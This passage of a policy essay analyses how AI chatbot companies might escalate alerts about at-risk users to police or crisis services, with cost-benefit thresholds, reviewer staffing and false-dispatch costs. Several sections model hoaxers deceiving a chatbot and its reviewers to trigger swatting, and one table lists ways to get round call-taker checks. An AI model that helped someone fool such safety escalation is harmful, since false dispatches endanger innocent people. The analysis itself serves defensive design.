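| Broomfield, Colorado | 2004 | 2,508 | −7% |

Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. A senior police official in Broomfield told the researchers that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers attend alarms in quiet periods. Owners there had little reason to pay for a guard. In Dallas, the rule covered only business alarms.

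The Dallas rule lasted about 18 months. The city council repealed it by 11 votes to 4, against the police chief's recommendation, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007). Most members thought police should answer alarms, not business owners or guards. A local alarm association had pointed to a 3% rise in business burglaries in 2006, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Verified Response in Dallas Receives Mixed Response*. A change that small could easily be due to chance.

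In *SIAC Alert*, Margulies (2025) gives the alarm industry's case against the rule. Only a handful of the country's 18,000 public safety agencies have used it, and Madison and San Jose withdrew it after opposition from businesses and homeowners. Margulies complains that Seattle's police gave less than a month's notice of their version and held no public hearing. The head of one alarm company told FOX 13 Seattle (*Seattle Police*) that the industry could not upgrade 65,000 systems in time. That is a good argument for a longer transition, but it doesn't show that the rule fails once the equipment is in place.

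Residents may also feel that the city has taken away a service. The *Column* piece cites a poll in which almost three-quarters of business owners said that, other things being equal, they would not locate in a city that didn't guarantee an immediate police response to alarms. Salt Lake City's business owners weren't getting an immediate response before the rule either, since officers took 40 minutes to respond.

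Seattle police now respond to an alarm if there is audio, video or eyewitness evidence of a break-in or if someone presses a panic alarm, but not if a sensor has merely been tripped. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, the city's 911 centre received about 13,000 burglary alarm calls in 2023, and police confirmed a crime in fewer than 4% of them.

Audio is the weakest of these forms of evidence. When operators listened to live sound from a building before calling police, 80% of the resulting alarms were false in London and 96% were false in Fremont, California, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. A thump could come from a burglar or a cat, whereas video shows who is there. In Sandy Springs, Georgia, an alarm company's footage showed three people apparently burgling a construction site. Police were searching for a missing child at the time but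 still sent officers, who arrested all three, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

Video also adds almost no delay, since an operator can look immediately. But a human check of images can fail, as it did in Baltimore County, and hoaxers have taken over people's doorbell cameras. A guard who walks around the building is much harder to fool, but takes longer.

Some cities make exceptions where a missed break-in would be especially dangerous. According to SDM's *Verified Response Experiment Begins in Fremont*, police there kept responding to disturbances at four gun stores and to 20 homeland security sites. A lower threshold for a few places adds little police work, because even a high rate of false alarms produces few calls from 24 addresses.

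### Second phone calls and fines

Two-call verification requires the monitoring company to try a second number, such as the owner's mobile phone, before it contacts police. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that this reduces false alarm calls by around 25% to 40%. Seattle had 26% fewer false dispatches in the year after it required two calls and made companies and alarm users register, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%*. The city made both changes together, so the second call may account for only part of the drop.

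A second call takes perhaps a minute, which is a short delay even during a burglary. It works well if the owner has just come home and forgotten the code, but badly if the owner is on holiday and doesn't know what is happening at the house. Police can't verify that companies make the calls, and some companies skip them because they fear being sued if a crime turns out to be real.

Fines, registration and stricter checks by alarm companies can achieve more together. Schaenman, Horvath and Hatry (2012), in *Opportunities for Police Cost Savings Without Sacrificing Service Quality*, found reductions of about 60% in Seattle and in Montgomery County, Maryland, where police saved about $6 million a year. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, notes that the study is not a scientific evaluation. Montgomery County's fines rose from $25 for a home's second false alarm to $1,000 for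 the fifteenth.

These measures reduce the number of false alarms, but the remaining alarms are not much more likely to be real. After Los Angeles began penalising addresses with two false alarms a year, alarm calls fell by 21%, but 96% of the alarms officers attended were still false, almost the same share as before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. Seattle eventually adopted verified response after years of fees and phone checks.

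The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that the initial reductions in false alarms from fines generally fade, and that cities without vigorous follow-up may collect only 60% of what they are owed. The alarm industry disputes the need for stricter measures. Margulies cites data from four areas where 87% of alarm users had no police dispatch in a year, so a few sites cause most of the dispatches. Targeting those sites would be fairer to careful owners, although careful owners' alarms may be just as likely to be false when they go off.

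Administrative rules such as permit requirements can also prevent help in a real emergency, because a permit's status doesn't indicate whether an alarm is real. In November 2026, burglars broke into a Sacramento restaurant and set off its alarm, but police did not come because the alarm permit had expired, according to CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026).

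Suspending service after repeated false alarms is also easy to abuse. Los Angeles later began requiring verification before responding to any address with two false alarms in 12 months. A burglar could trigger those two false alarms by rattling a shop's door on earlier nights. If an AI company stopped acting on alerts about a user after several false ones, a stalker could stage the false alerts in the same way.

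### Checks on suspected hoax calls

Hoaxers choose stories to pass the checks a call-taker is likely to make. Guidance from CISA, the FBI and the Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends several checks but includes no figures for how many hoaxes they catch or how many genuine callers they delay. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | Delay if officers wait for it | How a hoaxer could get round it |
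|---|---|---|
| Ring the caller back | Under a minute | Answer on an internet number |
| Phone a known contact at the site | A minute or two | Choose a home with no contact on file |
| Ask for details only a witness would know | A minute or more | Research the address first |
| Look up a register of likely targets | Seconds | Choose somebody who isn't on it |
| Warn officers on the way | None | Tell a story that raises no suspicion |

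Centres can avoid most of these delays by sending officers immediately and checking the alarm while the officers drive. The result then affects how officers approach the building and whether the centre cancels the response.

Callback has become less reliable. In the survey of emergency-centre staff that the alliance ran with APCO, 549 of the 766 respondents identified faked caller IDs as a barrier to verification, and 466 named internet phone services. If a hoaxer displays the victim's real number, a callback reaches the victim, who can say that nothing has happened. But a hoaxer who uses an internet number can answer the callback and repeat the story.

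Dispatchers can't tell from an unanswered callback whether someone needs help, because the caller may have hung up to hide or may have dialed by accident and put the phone away. Fenton (2026), in *Baltimore Police are supposed to check on 911 hang-ups*, reported that officers too often failed to check on these calls. The department now requires a patrol officer to respond to every hang-up or disconnected call. This protects people who can't speak, but it also sends officers to many accidental calls, including silent ones from devices.

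Asking a known contact is the most promising check for schools and large workplaces, because someone on site can see whether the reported emergency is happening. The alliance recommends arranging these contacts in advance. They are less useful for private homes, where the only people who could confirm the report may be the supposed victims.

Registers could help with repeat targets. In February 2026, a caller using an internet number claimed to have just shot his wife. Deputies found nothing, and the address belonged to a games company employee whom hoaxers had targeted before. A department in another state had received a similar call from the same number. A note on the address or a shared list of suspicious numbers could have warned the deputies before they arrived. But Andrew Finch, whom police killed in Wichita, had no reason to register because he didn't know the people who sent police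 to his door.

Probing questions work best against unprepared hoaxers. The alliance suggests asking for very detailed descriptions of the place and people involved, which someone reading from a script may not have prepared. It also warns that hoaxers study homes' layouts and learn family members' names beforehand, and that some play recordings of gunfire and screams. A genuine caller in shock may forget the street name, so a wrong answer justifies warning the officers that the call may be a hoax, but not calling them off.

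Warning officers is useful even if the call-taker is only slightly suspicious. Officers who know that a report is unconfirmed can approach more slowly and try to speak to the people inside. That approach would leave them less ready if the report were true, so the call-taker should tell them which details seem doubtful without calling the report a hoax.

Some companies now sell software to help call-takers judge calls. Software from AikiTech, an Arizona company, analyses the live transcript and call data and gives an assessment with reasons, but staff make the decision. The company has tested it on synthetic scenarios and public emergency-call data, but its product description gives no error rates. AikiTech offers to run the software on a centre's own past calls for free. A centre that accepted would need to include thousands of ordinary calls, because a test with equal numbers of false and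 ordinary calls would make the software look more reliable than it would be in use.

### Crisis lines and mobile teams

A tiered system matches the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. For someone in mental distress, the tiers might be a crisis counsellor by phone, then a mobile team of a medic and a mental health worker, then police. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired a startup called ThroughLine to direct users to crisis support when software flags a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. ThroughLine is also exploring a similar service for users drawn to violent extremism.

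Most people who contact a crisis line never need the higher tiers. The American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline has reported that fewer than 2% of its contacts require emergency services. Counsellors can often manage without them even in the most serious cases. In 2016, Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls from people counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 25%. The study relied on counsellors' reports and did not follow the callers afterwards, so it can't show how many stayed safe.

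The best-known mobile team was CAHOOTS in Eugene, Oregon, which sent a medic and a crisis worker in a van. The city's police analysed its work in 2019 and estimated that it diverted 5% to 8% of calls away from officers. This was well below the 17% its supporters often cited, because police would not have attended many of its calls anyway. The teams asked for police backup in 311 of roughly 17,700 calls, or 1.8%. The service ended in Eugene in 2025 after funding problems.

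Denver began a similar programme, STAR, in 2020. Its teams handled 748 calls in six months without an arrest or a request for police backup on safety grounds. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne compared police precincts with and without the service and estimated in 2022 that it reduced reports of minor offences, such as trespassing, by 34%, with no detectable effect on violent crime. Reports may have fallen partly because officers were not there to record offences, but the findings are still good evidence that neighbourhoods did not become more dangerous.

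Those low backup rates apply to calls that dispatchers had already judged suitable for an unarmed team. They don't show that such a team could safely visit someone who had told a chatbot about a gun. They are more relevant to the many users who write about suicide and threaten nobody else.

Rules can also keep a crisis team from taking calls it could handle. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *2026 City of Seattle Diversified Crisis Response Assessment* (2026) examined the police union's contract with the city. The contract allows dispatchers to send the city's crisis team as the primary responder, but only for certain types of call and under certain conditions. The same restrictions apply when team members choose to attend a call or come across someone in distress, situations that police policy had not previously covered. If an AI company referred a suicidal user to the city, police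 could therefore still respond.

Talking to a counsellor first adds several minutes, and a city with few mobile teams may take much longer to send one. These delays are acceptable for someone who feels hopeless but is safe for the evening. But someone who has swallowed pills needs an ambulance immediately, so a tiered system must be able to skip the lower tiers.

Tiered responses can reduce the harm from a false report, though they can't prevent one. If a stalker impersonates a victim and claims to be suicidal, and the company sends a counsellor or an unarmed team, the victim gets a confusing visit. If the stalker also mentions a gun and a hostage, the report goes to the top tier and armed officers come. Swatters already make such claims, so tiers protect people much better from false welfare checks than from swatting.

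### A separate channel for chatbot alerts

The former dispatcher writing for Police1 proposes that AI alerts reach emergency centres as data messages instead of phone calls. Each message would have to include its source, time, location, confidence score and a contact. Centres would decide whether to accept the messages and how to prioritise them, and supervisors would decide which become calls for service.

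This would have kept the automated calls from Colorado's ski slopes out of the queue for human callers. Officers would also know from the start that an alert came from software, which the first officer at Kenwood High School did not learn from the dispatch description. The delay depends on staffing, and a message might wait an hour on a busy night if no supervisor is watching the screen.

Centres could require senders to prove their identity, so that a stranger could not file an alert in a company's name. This would not stop a hoaxer who deceived the company's chatbot, because the alert really would come from the company. Confidence scores could also mislead, since alerts that two companies score at 90% may be correct at quite different rates. Centres could ask each company to report how often its past alerts at that score had been correct.

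The same article suggests putting a crisis counsellor between the chatbot and the emergency centre. With the user's permission, the chatbot would connect them to the counsellor and pass on a short summary. The counsellor would talk to the user and decide whether to call 911. This is better than having a company employee read a transcript, because the counsellor can ask questions. It is also harder to exploit, because an impersonator would have to deceive the counsellor in a live conversation, though hoaxers have deceived crisis lines before. A simpler proposal is a button in the chat that dials emergency services after prompting the user to confirm the address. The user would decide whether to call and the call-taker would ask the questions, but the button wouldn't help someone who won't press it.

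*Between 988 and 911*, a framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, proposes that companies refer users to the government only after human review finds a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence towards others. Companies would decide for themselves how to handle content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988. Each company would have to publish and follow a policy on violent threats, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

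The word "specific" would make this threshold higher than OpenAI's current one. Companies would then probably report fewer harmless users, but whether to report someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter might again be up to the company.

### Pausing a chat until a person reads it

Under a California bill, AB 1988, a companion chatbot would have to show a warning and contact details for 988 when software first detects a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). If the software detects a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to pause while a human moderator reads the statements in context, decides what to do under the company's published policy, and records the reasons. The moderator could end the pause, close the account, or notify a contact or the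 authorities.

There are no field results for AB 1988, a bill on companion chatbots. The Assembly passed it, but the Senate committee cancelled three hearings in June 2026 at the request of the bill's author, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues that companion chatbots can't care properly for people in crisis. A cable and broadband association opposes the bill because it considers the definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

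The bill sets no deadline for the moderator. An earlier version had a fixed 20-minute pause, so users knew when the chat would resume, but it did not require anyone to read the chat. The legislature found that interrupting repetitive thoughts can make people less impulsive, so a short break may help, but one that lasts all night could leave someone alone after they have confided in the only listener they trust.

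Fast reviews would need a fair number of staff. More than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. If 2% were in California and half of those triggered a pause, moderators would have to read 10,000 conversations a week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 full-time moderators, with more needed to cover nights and surges.

Because a mistaken pause does little harm, a company could pause chats on weaker evidence than it would need to call police. But users learn from the first warning that a second statement will interrupt the conversation, so someone who wants to continue can choose milder words. An impersonator who wants the chat to pause could repeat the threat until it does, which would guarantee that a moderator reads it. The moderator would then need a way to reach the real account holder before contacting anyone else.

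## Estimating the cost of each escalation threshold

When a system raises an alert, it has some estimate of the probability, p, that the emergency is real. Whether p is high enough to act on depends on two other quantities. B is the harm that a response averts if the emergency is real, and C is the harm that the response does if there is no emergency. Acting has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when:

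pB > (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the escalation threshold is:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B, the harm a response averts in a real emergency, to C, the harm it causes in a false alarm. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is a 1% probability that the emergency is real. If B and C are equal, it is 50%.

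B is the harm that a response averts, which can be much smaller than the total harm of the emergency. If the person would survive without help, or would die before anyone arrived, B is close to zero. If a response makes things worse even for people in danger, B is negative, and no probability of an emergency is high enough to justify sending one.

Different responses need different thresholds because their ratios differ so much. The ratios in this table are assumptions.

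| Response | B as a multiple of C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the user with a crisis line's number | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Ambulance | 500 | 0.2% |
| Armed police who expect a gunman | 10 | 9.1% |

An unneeded message takes its reader a few seconds. An unneeded ambulance occupies a crew for an hour and may delay help for another patient, but it seldom hurts the person it was sent to, whereas armed police sent on a false alarm can kill somebody.

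Each response should also be compared with the next mildest one rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a police visit would save 25 of every 1,000 people in real danger and a counsellor's phone call would save 20. The police visit then saves only five more people than the call, so the threshold for choosing it is about five times as high as it would be if the alternative were doing nothing.

### What a false dispatch costs

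Police time is the easiest cost to measure. Ratcliffe (2021), in *Policing and public health calls for service in Philadelphia*, used dispatch records to add up the time every officer spent on every call in 2019. Officers handled 79,211 calls that dispatchers had classed as medical or public health matters, including welfare checks, and spent the equivalent of 13,097 7.5-hour shifts on them. That is 1.24 officer-hours a call, or about $120 if an hour costs $100. Calls classed as crimes took 1.47 officer-hours each, and a hoax about a gunman can take far more.

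A false call also delays the people who call after it, especially where call-takers are scarce. About a quarter of the positions at American 911 centres were vacant between 2019 and 2022, according to a survey by two dispatch organisations, IAED and NASNA (2023). Staffing has improved a little since then. EMS1 (2025) reported that 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier. Axios' *Most U.S. emergency call centers are understaffed* (2023) quotes an emergency-software executive saying that callers were waiting in a queue until a call-taker was free, and Brooklyn Eagle's *911 workers say centers are understaffed* (2023) describes people in St Louis struggling to get through about a trapped woman. Centres can't expand quickly to handle extra calls from AI systems. Los Angeles hired 56 trainee call-takers in 2025, down from 144 the year before, and expected the 2025 trainees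 to qualify fully only by October 2026, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2025).

The standard queueing formula for call centres shows that false calls delay real callers more when a centre is understaffed. Suppose a centre has four call-takers and receives 40 real calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. Callers wait an average of 16 seconds, and four additional false calls an hour raise that to 23 seconds. With one position vacant, the average wait is 80 seconds without the false calls and 122 seconds with them. Each false call therefore adds about one minute to the real callers' total wait at the fully staffed centre and about seven minutes at the understaffed one. Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm a minute of waiting does to an average caller, so any price put on it is a guess.

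The risk of death during a false welfare check is harder to estimate, because no national count of welfare checks exists. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) covered only incidents in which police shot and injured someone, about 1,769 people a year. Among these shootings, those at welfare checks were 74% more likely to be fatal than those that followed reports of gunfire (Medical Xpress, 2024). This widely repeated figure doesn't measure the chance that police will shoot someone at a welfare check.

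A rough estimate is still possible. Police killed at least 116 people in 2025 after responding to reports of erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis, according to Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026). Philadelphia has one health-related police call a year for every 20 residents. At that rate, the whole country would have about 17 million calls a year, or one death per 147,000 calls. But many of Philadelphia's calls were about people who were simply ill. If only a tenth resembled a welfare check or a mental health crisis, the risk would be one in 15,000. At $10 million per life, a common value in American cost estimates, the expected cost is between $70 and $700 a visit.

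A falsely flagged user may face less risk than that average. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, reviewed 2,454 shootings from 2015 to 2020 that involved signs of mental illness or substance use. In 81% of them, reports described the injured person as threatening or attacking others, and about half of those shot had a gun. Someone who was only writing a crime novel would probably be calm when officers knocked. But 10% of the people shot had shown only signs of harming themselves, and 5% had shown no symptoms. A dispatch started 82% of the encounters. *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), by Mapping Police Violence, a campaign group that compiles its counts from news reports, shows a similar pattern for deaths. Of 260 people killed in 2025 who had shown signs of mental illness, 231 died after a call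 for service.

Officers use non-fatal force far more often than deadly force. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) describes an investigation that matched mental health calls with use-of-force records in 16 cities. For every death of a person in crisis, the investigation found 78 cases of non-fatal force, which included Taser shocks and, in some cities, handcuffing. Combined with the estimates above, this ratio implies that officers use force in one in 190 to one in 1,900 visits.

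In one of the cases, a false positive led to violence. In January 2024, Kabira Yakini of Louisville, Kentucky, said on a Facebook livestream that she wished she and her children could leave this earth painlessly. She was venting, but a viewer took it as a plan. Yakini told the officers at her door that she was fine and that her sister was on the way. An officer pushed in and threw her to the ground, banging her head, and police took her to hospital against her will. Louisville has a programme that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that she had not been eligible because the 911 call came from a third party, as a referral from an AI company would.

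### Involuntary detention and silence

Detention in a psychiatric hospital may be the greatest harm a false dispatch can cause, and the evidence for the size of that harm comes mainly from one disputed paper. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom emergency doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Patients were assigned to doctors almost at random, and some doctors hospitalised more patients than others. The paper compared similar patients who saw doctors more or less inclined to hospitalise, to estimate how hospitalisation affected "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would have detained and others released.

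For those patients, hospitalisation raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, and more people stayed in homeless shelters. Lost jobs and housing may therefore explain part of the harm. A typical stay in hospital cost $8,375.

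The writer Freddie deBoer calls for the paper's retraction in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. Even if the paper's estimate is right, it applies to borderline patients in one county where doctors hospitalised most of the people they evaluated, and not to patients whom every doctor would detain. A user who had been joking would probably never reach the borderline group, but a user who was unhappy and in no immediate danger might well reach it, and many false positives would be users of this second kind.

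If the estimate is correct, each such detention costs about $110,000. The added risk of death accounts for $100,000 of that, at $10 million per life, and the stay and lost earnings account for the rest. The share of false welfare checks that end in detention is unknown. If it were 1%, detention would add $1,100 to the average cost of a false dispatch, more than all the other items combined.

| Cost per false welfare check | Low | Central | High | Basis |
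|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' time | $120 | $120 | $120 | Philadelphia records, assumed hourly cost |
| Death | $70 | $200 | $700 | Count of deaths, guessed number of visits |
| Non-fatal force | $3 | $10 | $30 | 78 cases per death, guessed $5,000 each |
| Involuntary detention | $0 | $1,100 | $5,500 | Allegheny estimate, guessed 0%, 1% or 5% detained |
| Delay to other callers | $10 | $50 | $200 | Guess |
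| Fear and humiliation | $100 | $500 | $1,500 | Guess |
| Total, rounded | $300 | $2,000 | $8,000 | |

The table leaves out people who stop confiding in a chatbot because they have heard it might send police. Amy Watson, a professor of social work, told MindSite News that people who want to avoid the police put off seeking help until their situation is dire. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert to another person might have saved her, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

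C doesn't include this harm, because it affects people whom police never visit. It depends on what users believe about the company's policy, and one frightening news story could affect those beliefs more than a thousand mistakes that get no publicity. The harm has to be subtracted from the policy's total benefit, after the threshold rule has been applied to individual alerts.

### What a response averts

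There is even less evidence on B. Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths a police visit prevents among people whom a chatbot company reports. The closest evidence is also from Allegheny County. When relatives or friends ask the county to have someone evaluated, an official decides whether to approve the request. If the official approves it, police take the person to hospital. The county assigns these officials at random, and their approval rates range from 73% to 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect of the evaluation, whether or not a doctor then hospitalised the person.

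The study found no significant effect on deaths by suicide or overdose, or on violent crime charges. The estimates leaned towards harm, but they were very noisy and can't rule out a useful benefit. They also apply only to requests on which officials might disagree, which excludes somebody who has just swallowed pills, whom an ambulance can help in ways that an evaluation cannot. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that every visit to a person in distress does some good.

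A central value for B therefore has to be a guess. Suppose that someone in imminent danger has a 10% chance of dying over the next few days without a response, and that a police welfare check would prevent a quarter of those deaths. Each check would prevent an average of 0.025 deaths, a benefit worth $250,000. B would be $20,000 if the chance of death were 2% and the check prevented a tenth of the deaths, or $1 million if the chance were 20% and the check prevented half.

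With central values for both B and C, the threshold for a police welfare check is 2,000 ÷ 252,000, or 0.8%. It rises to 29% with the lowest B and the highest C, and falls to 0.03% with the highest B and the lowest C. Small improvements in a detector could not make up for this nearly thousandfold uncertainty.

B could be much larger for threats to others, since one attack can kill many people. But a company would also have to multiply B by the chance that police could do anything about someone who had not yet committed a crime.

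### Three settings for 100 million users

Every input in this example is an assumption. A chatbot has 100 million weekly users, all in the United States, and one in 100,000 is in imminent danger in a given week, which makes 1,000 real cases. The company can set its software to a low, middle or high threshold. The low threshold catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users. The middle one catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.01%, and the high one catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.0001%.

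The company can also hire reviewers, who read each flagged conversation and forward 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alerts.

| Setting | Real cases flagged | False alerts | Real cases after review | False alerts after review | Reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 1,000,000 | 903 | 50,000 | 1,000,950 |
| Middle | 800 | 10,000 | 760 | 500 | 10,800 |
| High | 500 | 100 | 475 | 5 | 600 |

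Published tests of crisis detectors have used too few harmless conversations to show whether any detector could achieve the middle setting's false-positive rate, let alone the high setting's. For comparison, Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter. That is about 15 a week from a much larger user base.

The low setting without reviewers would overwhelm the police. Americans call 911 about 4.6 million times a week, so a million false alerts a week would increase call volume by more than a fifth. Responding to them would take about 31,000 full-time officers, at 1.24 officer-hours each. Reviewers would help, but the company would need about 4,200 of them, at ten minutes a conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to read.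 The middle setting needs about 45 full-time reviewers, which any large AI company could afford.

Some users would trigger more false alerts than others. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, analyses systems that flag anyone who matches enough warning signs on a long list. If there are 1,000 signs, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, that person will match five on average. A rule that flags people with at least 15 matches would still flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. The same formula implies that an innocent person with twice as many expected matches is about 370 times as likely to reach 15. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot all day could have twice as many expected matches as someone who asks it for recipes.

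### Pricing the settings

The next table shows net benefits in millions of dollars a week. Each figure is the number of real cases times B, minus the number of false alerts times C, minus about $8 for each review (ten minutes at $50 an hour). The columns use the pessimistic, central and optimistic values from above.

| Setting | B $20,000, C $8,000 | B $250,000, C $2,000 | B $1 million, C $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
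| Low | −7,981 | −1,763 | 650 |
| Low, with reviewers | −390 | 117 | 879 |
| Middle | −64 | 180 | 797 |
| Middle, with reviewers | 11 | 189 | 760 |
| High | 9 | 125 | 500 |
| High, with reviewers | 9 | 119 | 475 |

The middle setting with reviewers does best in the first two columns and reasonably well in the third. The low setting without reviewers is worse than the middle one in every column. These rankings are more reliable than the dollar amounts, which depend directly on guesses about how many lives a visit saves.

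The 0.8% threshold applies to the extra alerts that a lower setting adds, so a company that looked only at the average quality of its alerts could choose badly. With reviewers, 1.8% of the low setting's alerts are real, which is above the threshold, but the middle setting would have caught most of those real cases anyway. Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds about 143 real cases and 49,500 false alerts, so only 0.3% of the extra alerts are real, which is below the threshold.

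Besides costing wages, reviewers wrongly dismiss some real cases. At the middle setting, they prevent 9,500 false dispatches, worth $19 million at the central values, but lose 40 real cases, worth $10 million. At the high setting, they prevent only 95 false dispatches and lose 25 real cases, so the company does better without them. The same reasoning applies to ambulances, where a false alarm costs little and a delay can be fatal. If B is more than about 240 times C, reviewers with these error rates do more harm than good at the middle setting too.

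Reviewers' accuracy is one of the weakest inputs. The assumption that they pass only 5% of false alerts may be too optimistic, because the harmless conversations they see are the ones that looked enough like emergencies for the software to flag them. A company that tested its reviewers on randomly chosen harmless conversations would overestimate their accuracy. With the central values, reviewers at the middle setting are worth having only if they reject at least half of the false alerts.

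The base rate is also a guess. If only one user in a million were in imminent danger, the middle setting without reviewers would catch 80 real cases and still produce 10,000 false alerts. At the central values, its benefits and costs would both be $20 million, for a net benefit of zero. Adding reviewers would raise the net benefit to about $18 million, compared with $12 million for the high setting without reviewers.

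Some people will object to adding up the harms at all, because an innocent user whom police throw to the ground never agreed to bear that risk to save someone else's life. One way to reflect the objection is to count harm to wrongly reported people ten times over, which raises C from $2,000 to $20,000 and the threshold from 0.8% to 7.4%. The middle setting then only breaks even without reviewers, but with them it still does better than the high setting. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because anyone who thinks a company may not impose such a risk without consent will reject the calculation whatever weights it uses.

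The result could change more if fear of the police stops users from discussing suicide. At the central values, the middle setting with reviewers saves the equivalent of about 19 lives a week. Suppose that 200,000 of the 100 million users discuss suicide each week, and that this fear makes a tenth of them stop. If one in every 1,000 of those 20,000 people died as a result, the 20 deaths would cancel the benefit. Researchers have not measured either rate, so a company can't yet show that such a policy saves lives on balance.

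### Adding an attacker

So far, the example assumes that nobody is trying to fool the system. The expected harm from people who are trying is:

number of attempts × success rate × harm per success

This formula does not include the false-positive rate on honest users. A company could eliminate false alarms from honest users and still pass every hoax on to emergency responders.

A hoaxer who writes exactly what a person in danger would write will pass each stage as often as that person does, so the hoaxer's success rate depends on how well the system catches real emergencies. At the middle setting, the software flags 80% of real cases and reviewers forward 95% of those, so a perfect imitation succeeds 76% of the time. Police visit honest, harmless users only once in 200,000 user-weeks. If the company improves its detection of real cases by reading the same text more carefully, perfect imitations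 will also succeed more often.

Few hoaxers write perfectly, but they can try repeatedly. A hoaxer with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, unless the company notices and stops them.

The police can't be relied on to filter out the false alarms that the company passes on. Ozebek (2026), in *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals*, reports that Los Angeles police train their dispatchers to recognise hoaxes but must still send at least some officers to calls that look like hoaxes. The department received at least 59 reports of false emergencies in 2025. In a city of 3.9 million people, that is the same rate as about 29 a week among 100 million people.

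Suppose the chatbot attracts 100 hoax attempts a week, about three times that rate. At a 76% success rate, police would respond to 76 of them. The hoaxers would write about guns and hostages, so each successful hoax would do more harm than a welfare check. At an assumed $25,000 each, the hoaxes would cost $1.9 million a week, compared with $1 million for all 500 honest errors.

The high setting with reviewers would cut honest errors to five a week. If hoaxers wrote more alarming messages and 76 hoaxes still got through, hoaxes would outnumber honest errors by about 15 to one.

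A company might respond by requiring an extra check before every dispatch, such as reaching the user on a verified phone number. If it sent no one when the user didn't answer, losing 1% of the 760 real cases this way would cost $1.9 million at the central values, as much as all the hoaxes. Under the pessimistic value of B, the check could lose about 12% of the real cases before it cost more than the hoaxes. The company could avoid most of this loss by using the check to decide what kind of response to request. If nobody answered, it could still request a welfare check and tell police that it had not confirmed the report of a gun.

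The other two terms in the formula are also worth reducing. Permanently linking each account to a real person would probably discourage some hoax attempts, but also some honest users who want privacy. Sending a milder response reduces the harm of each hoax that succeeds.

### Repeated checks and shared errors

How much protection extra checks add depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that a hoax that has fooled one check is no more likely than any other to fool the next. If each of three checks lets through 10% of hoaxes and their errors are independent, multiplying the rates gives 0.1%, so 100 attempts a week would produce one successful hoax every ten weeks. But if the same well-written story fools all three, 10% of hoaxes still get through, or ten a week.

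Most real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. For two checks that each let through a share s of hoaxes, the share that passes both is:

s² + r × s(1 − s)

Here r is the correlation between the two checks' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. With s at 10%, the result is 1% when r is 0, 5.5% when r is 0.5, and 10% when r is 1. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half of the protection that an independent second check would add.

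Pollanen describes the same problem in accidental false alarms. When warning signs tend to occur together, a long list of them provides much less information than the same number of independent signs. By one of the paper's approximations, 1,000 readings taken over time can be equivalent to only 50 independent ones if each reading stays related to those around it for about ten steps. A chatbot user may send dozens of alarming messages during one terrible evening, and counting each as independent evidence would greatly overstate the danger.

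Running the same language model over a transcript four times is a weak defence against a hoax, because every run uses the same false information. Another company's model may make different mistakes, but it would still have only what the hoaxer wrote, as would a human reviewer. A neighbour who can look through the window provides a much more independent check, as does a call to a phone number that the user verified months earlier, because the hoaxer would have to control the phone as well as the chat.

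A company can measure how often its checks miss the same hoaxes by writing test hoaxes and recording which checks each one passes. If ten of 100 test hoaxes pass the software and nine of those ten also pass the reviewers, the reviewers add almost no protection against hoaxes, even if they catch many honest mistakes.
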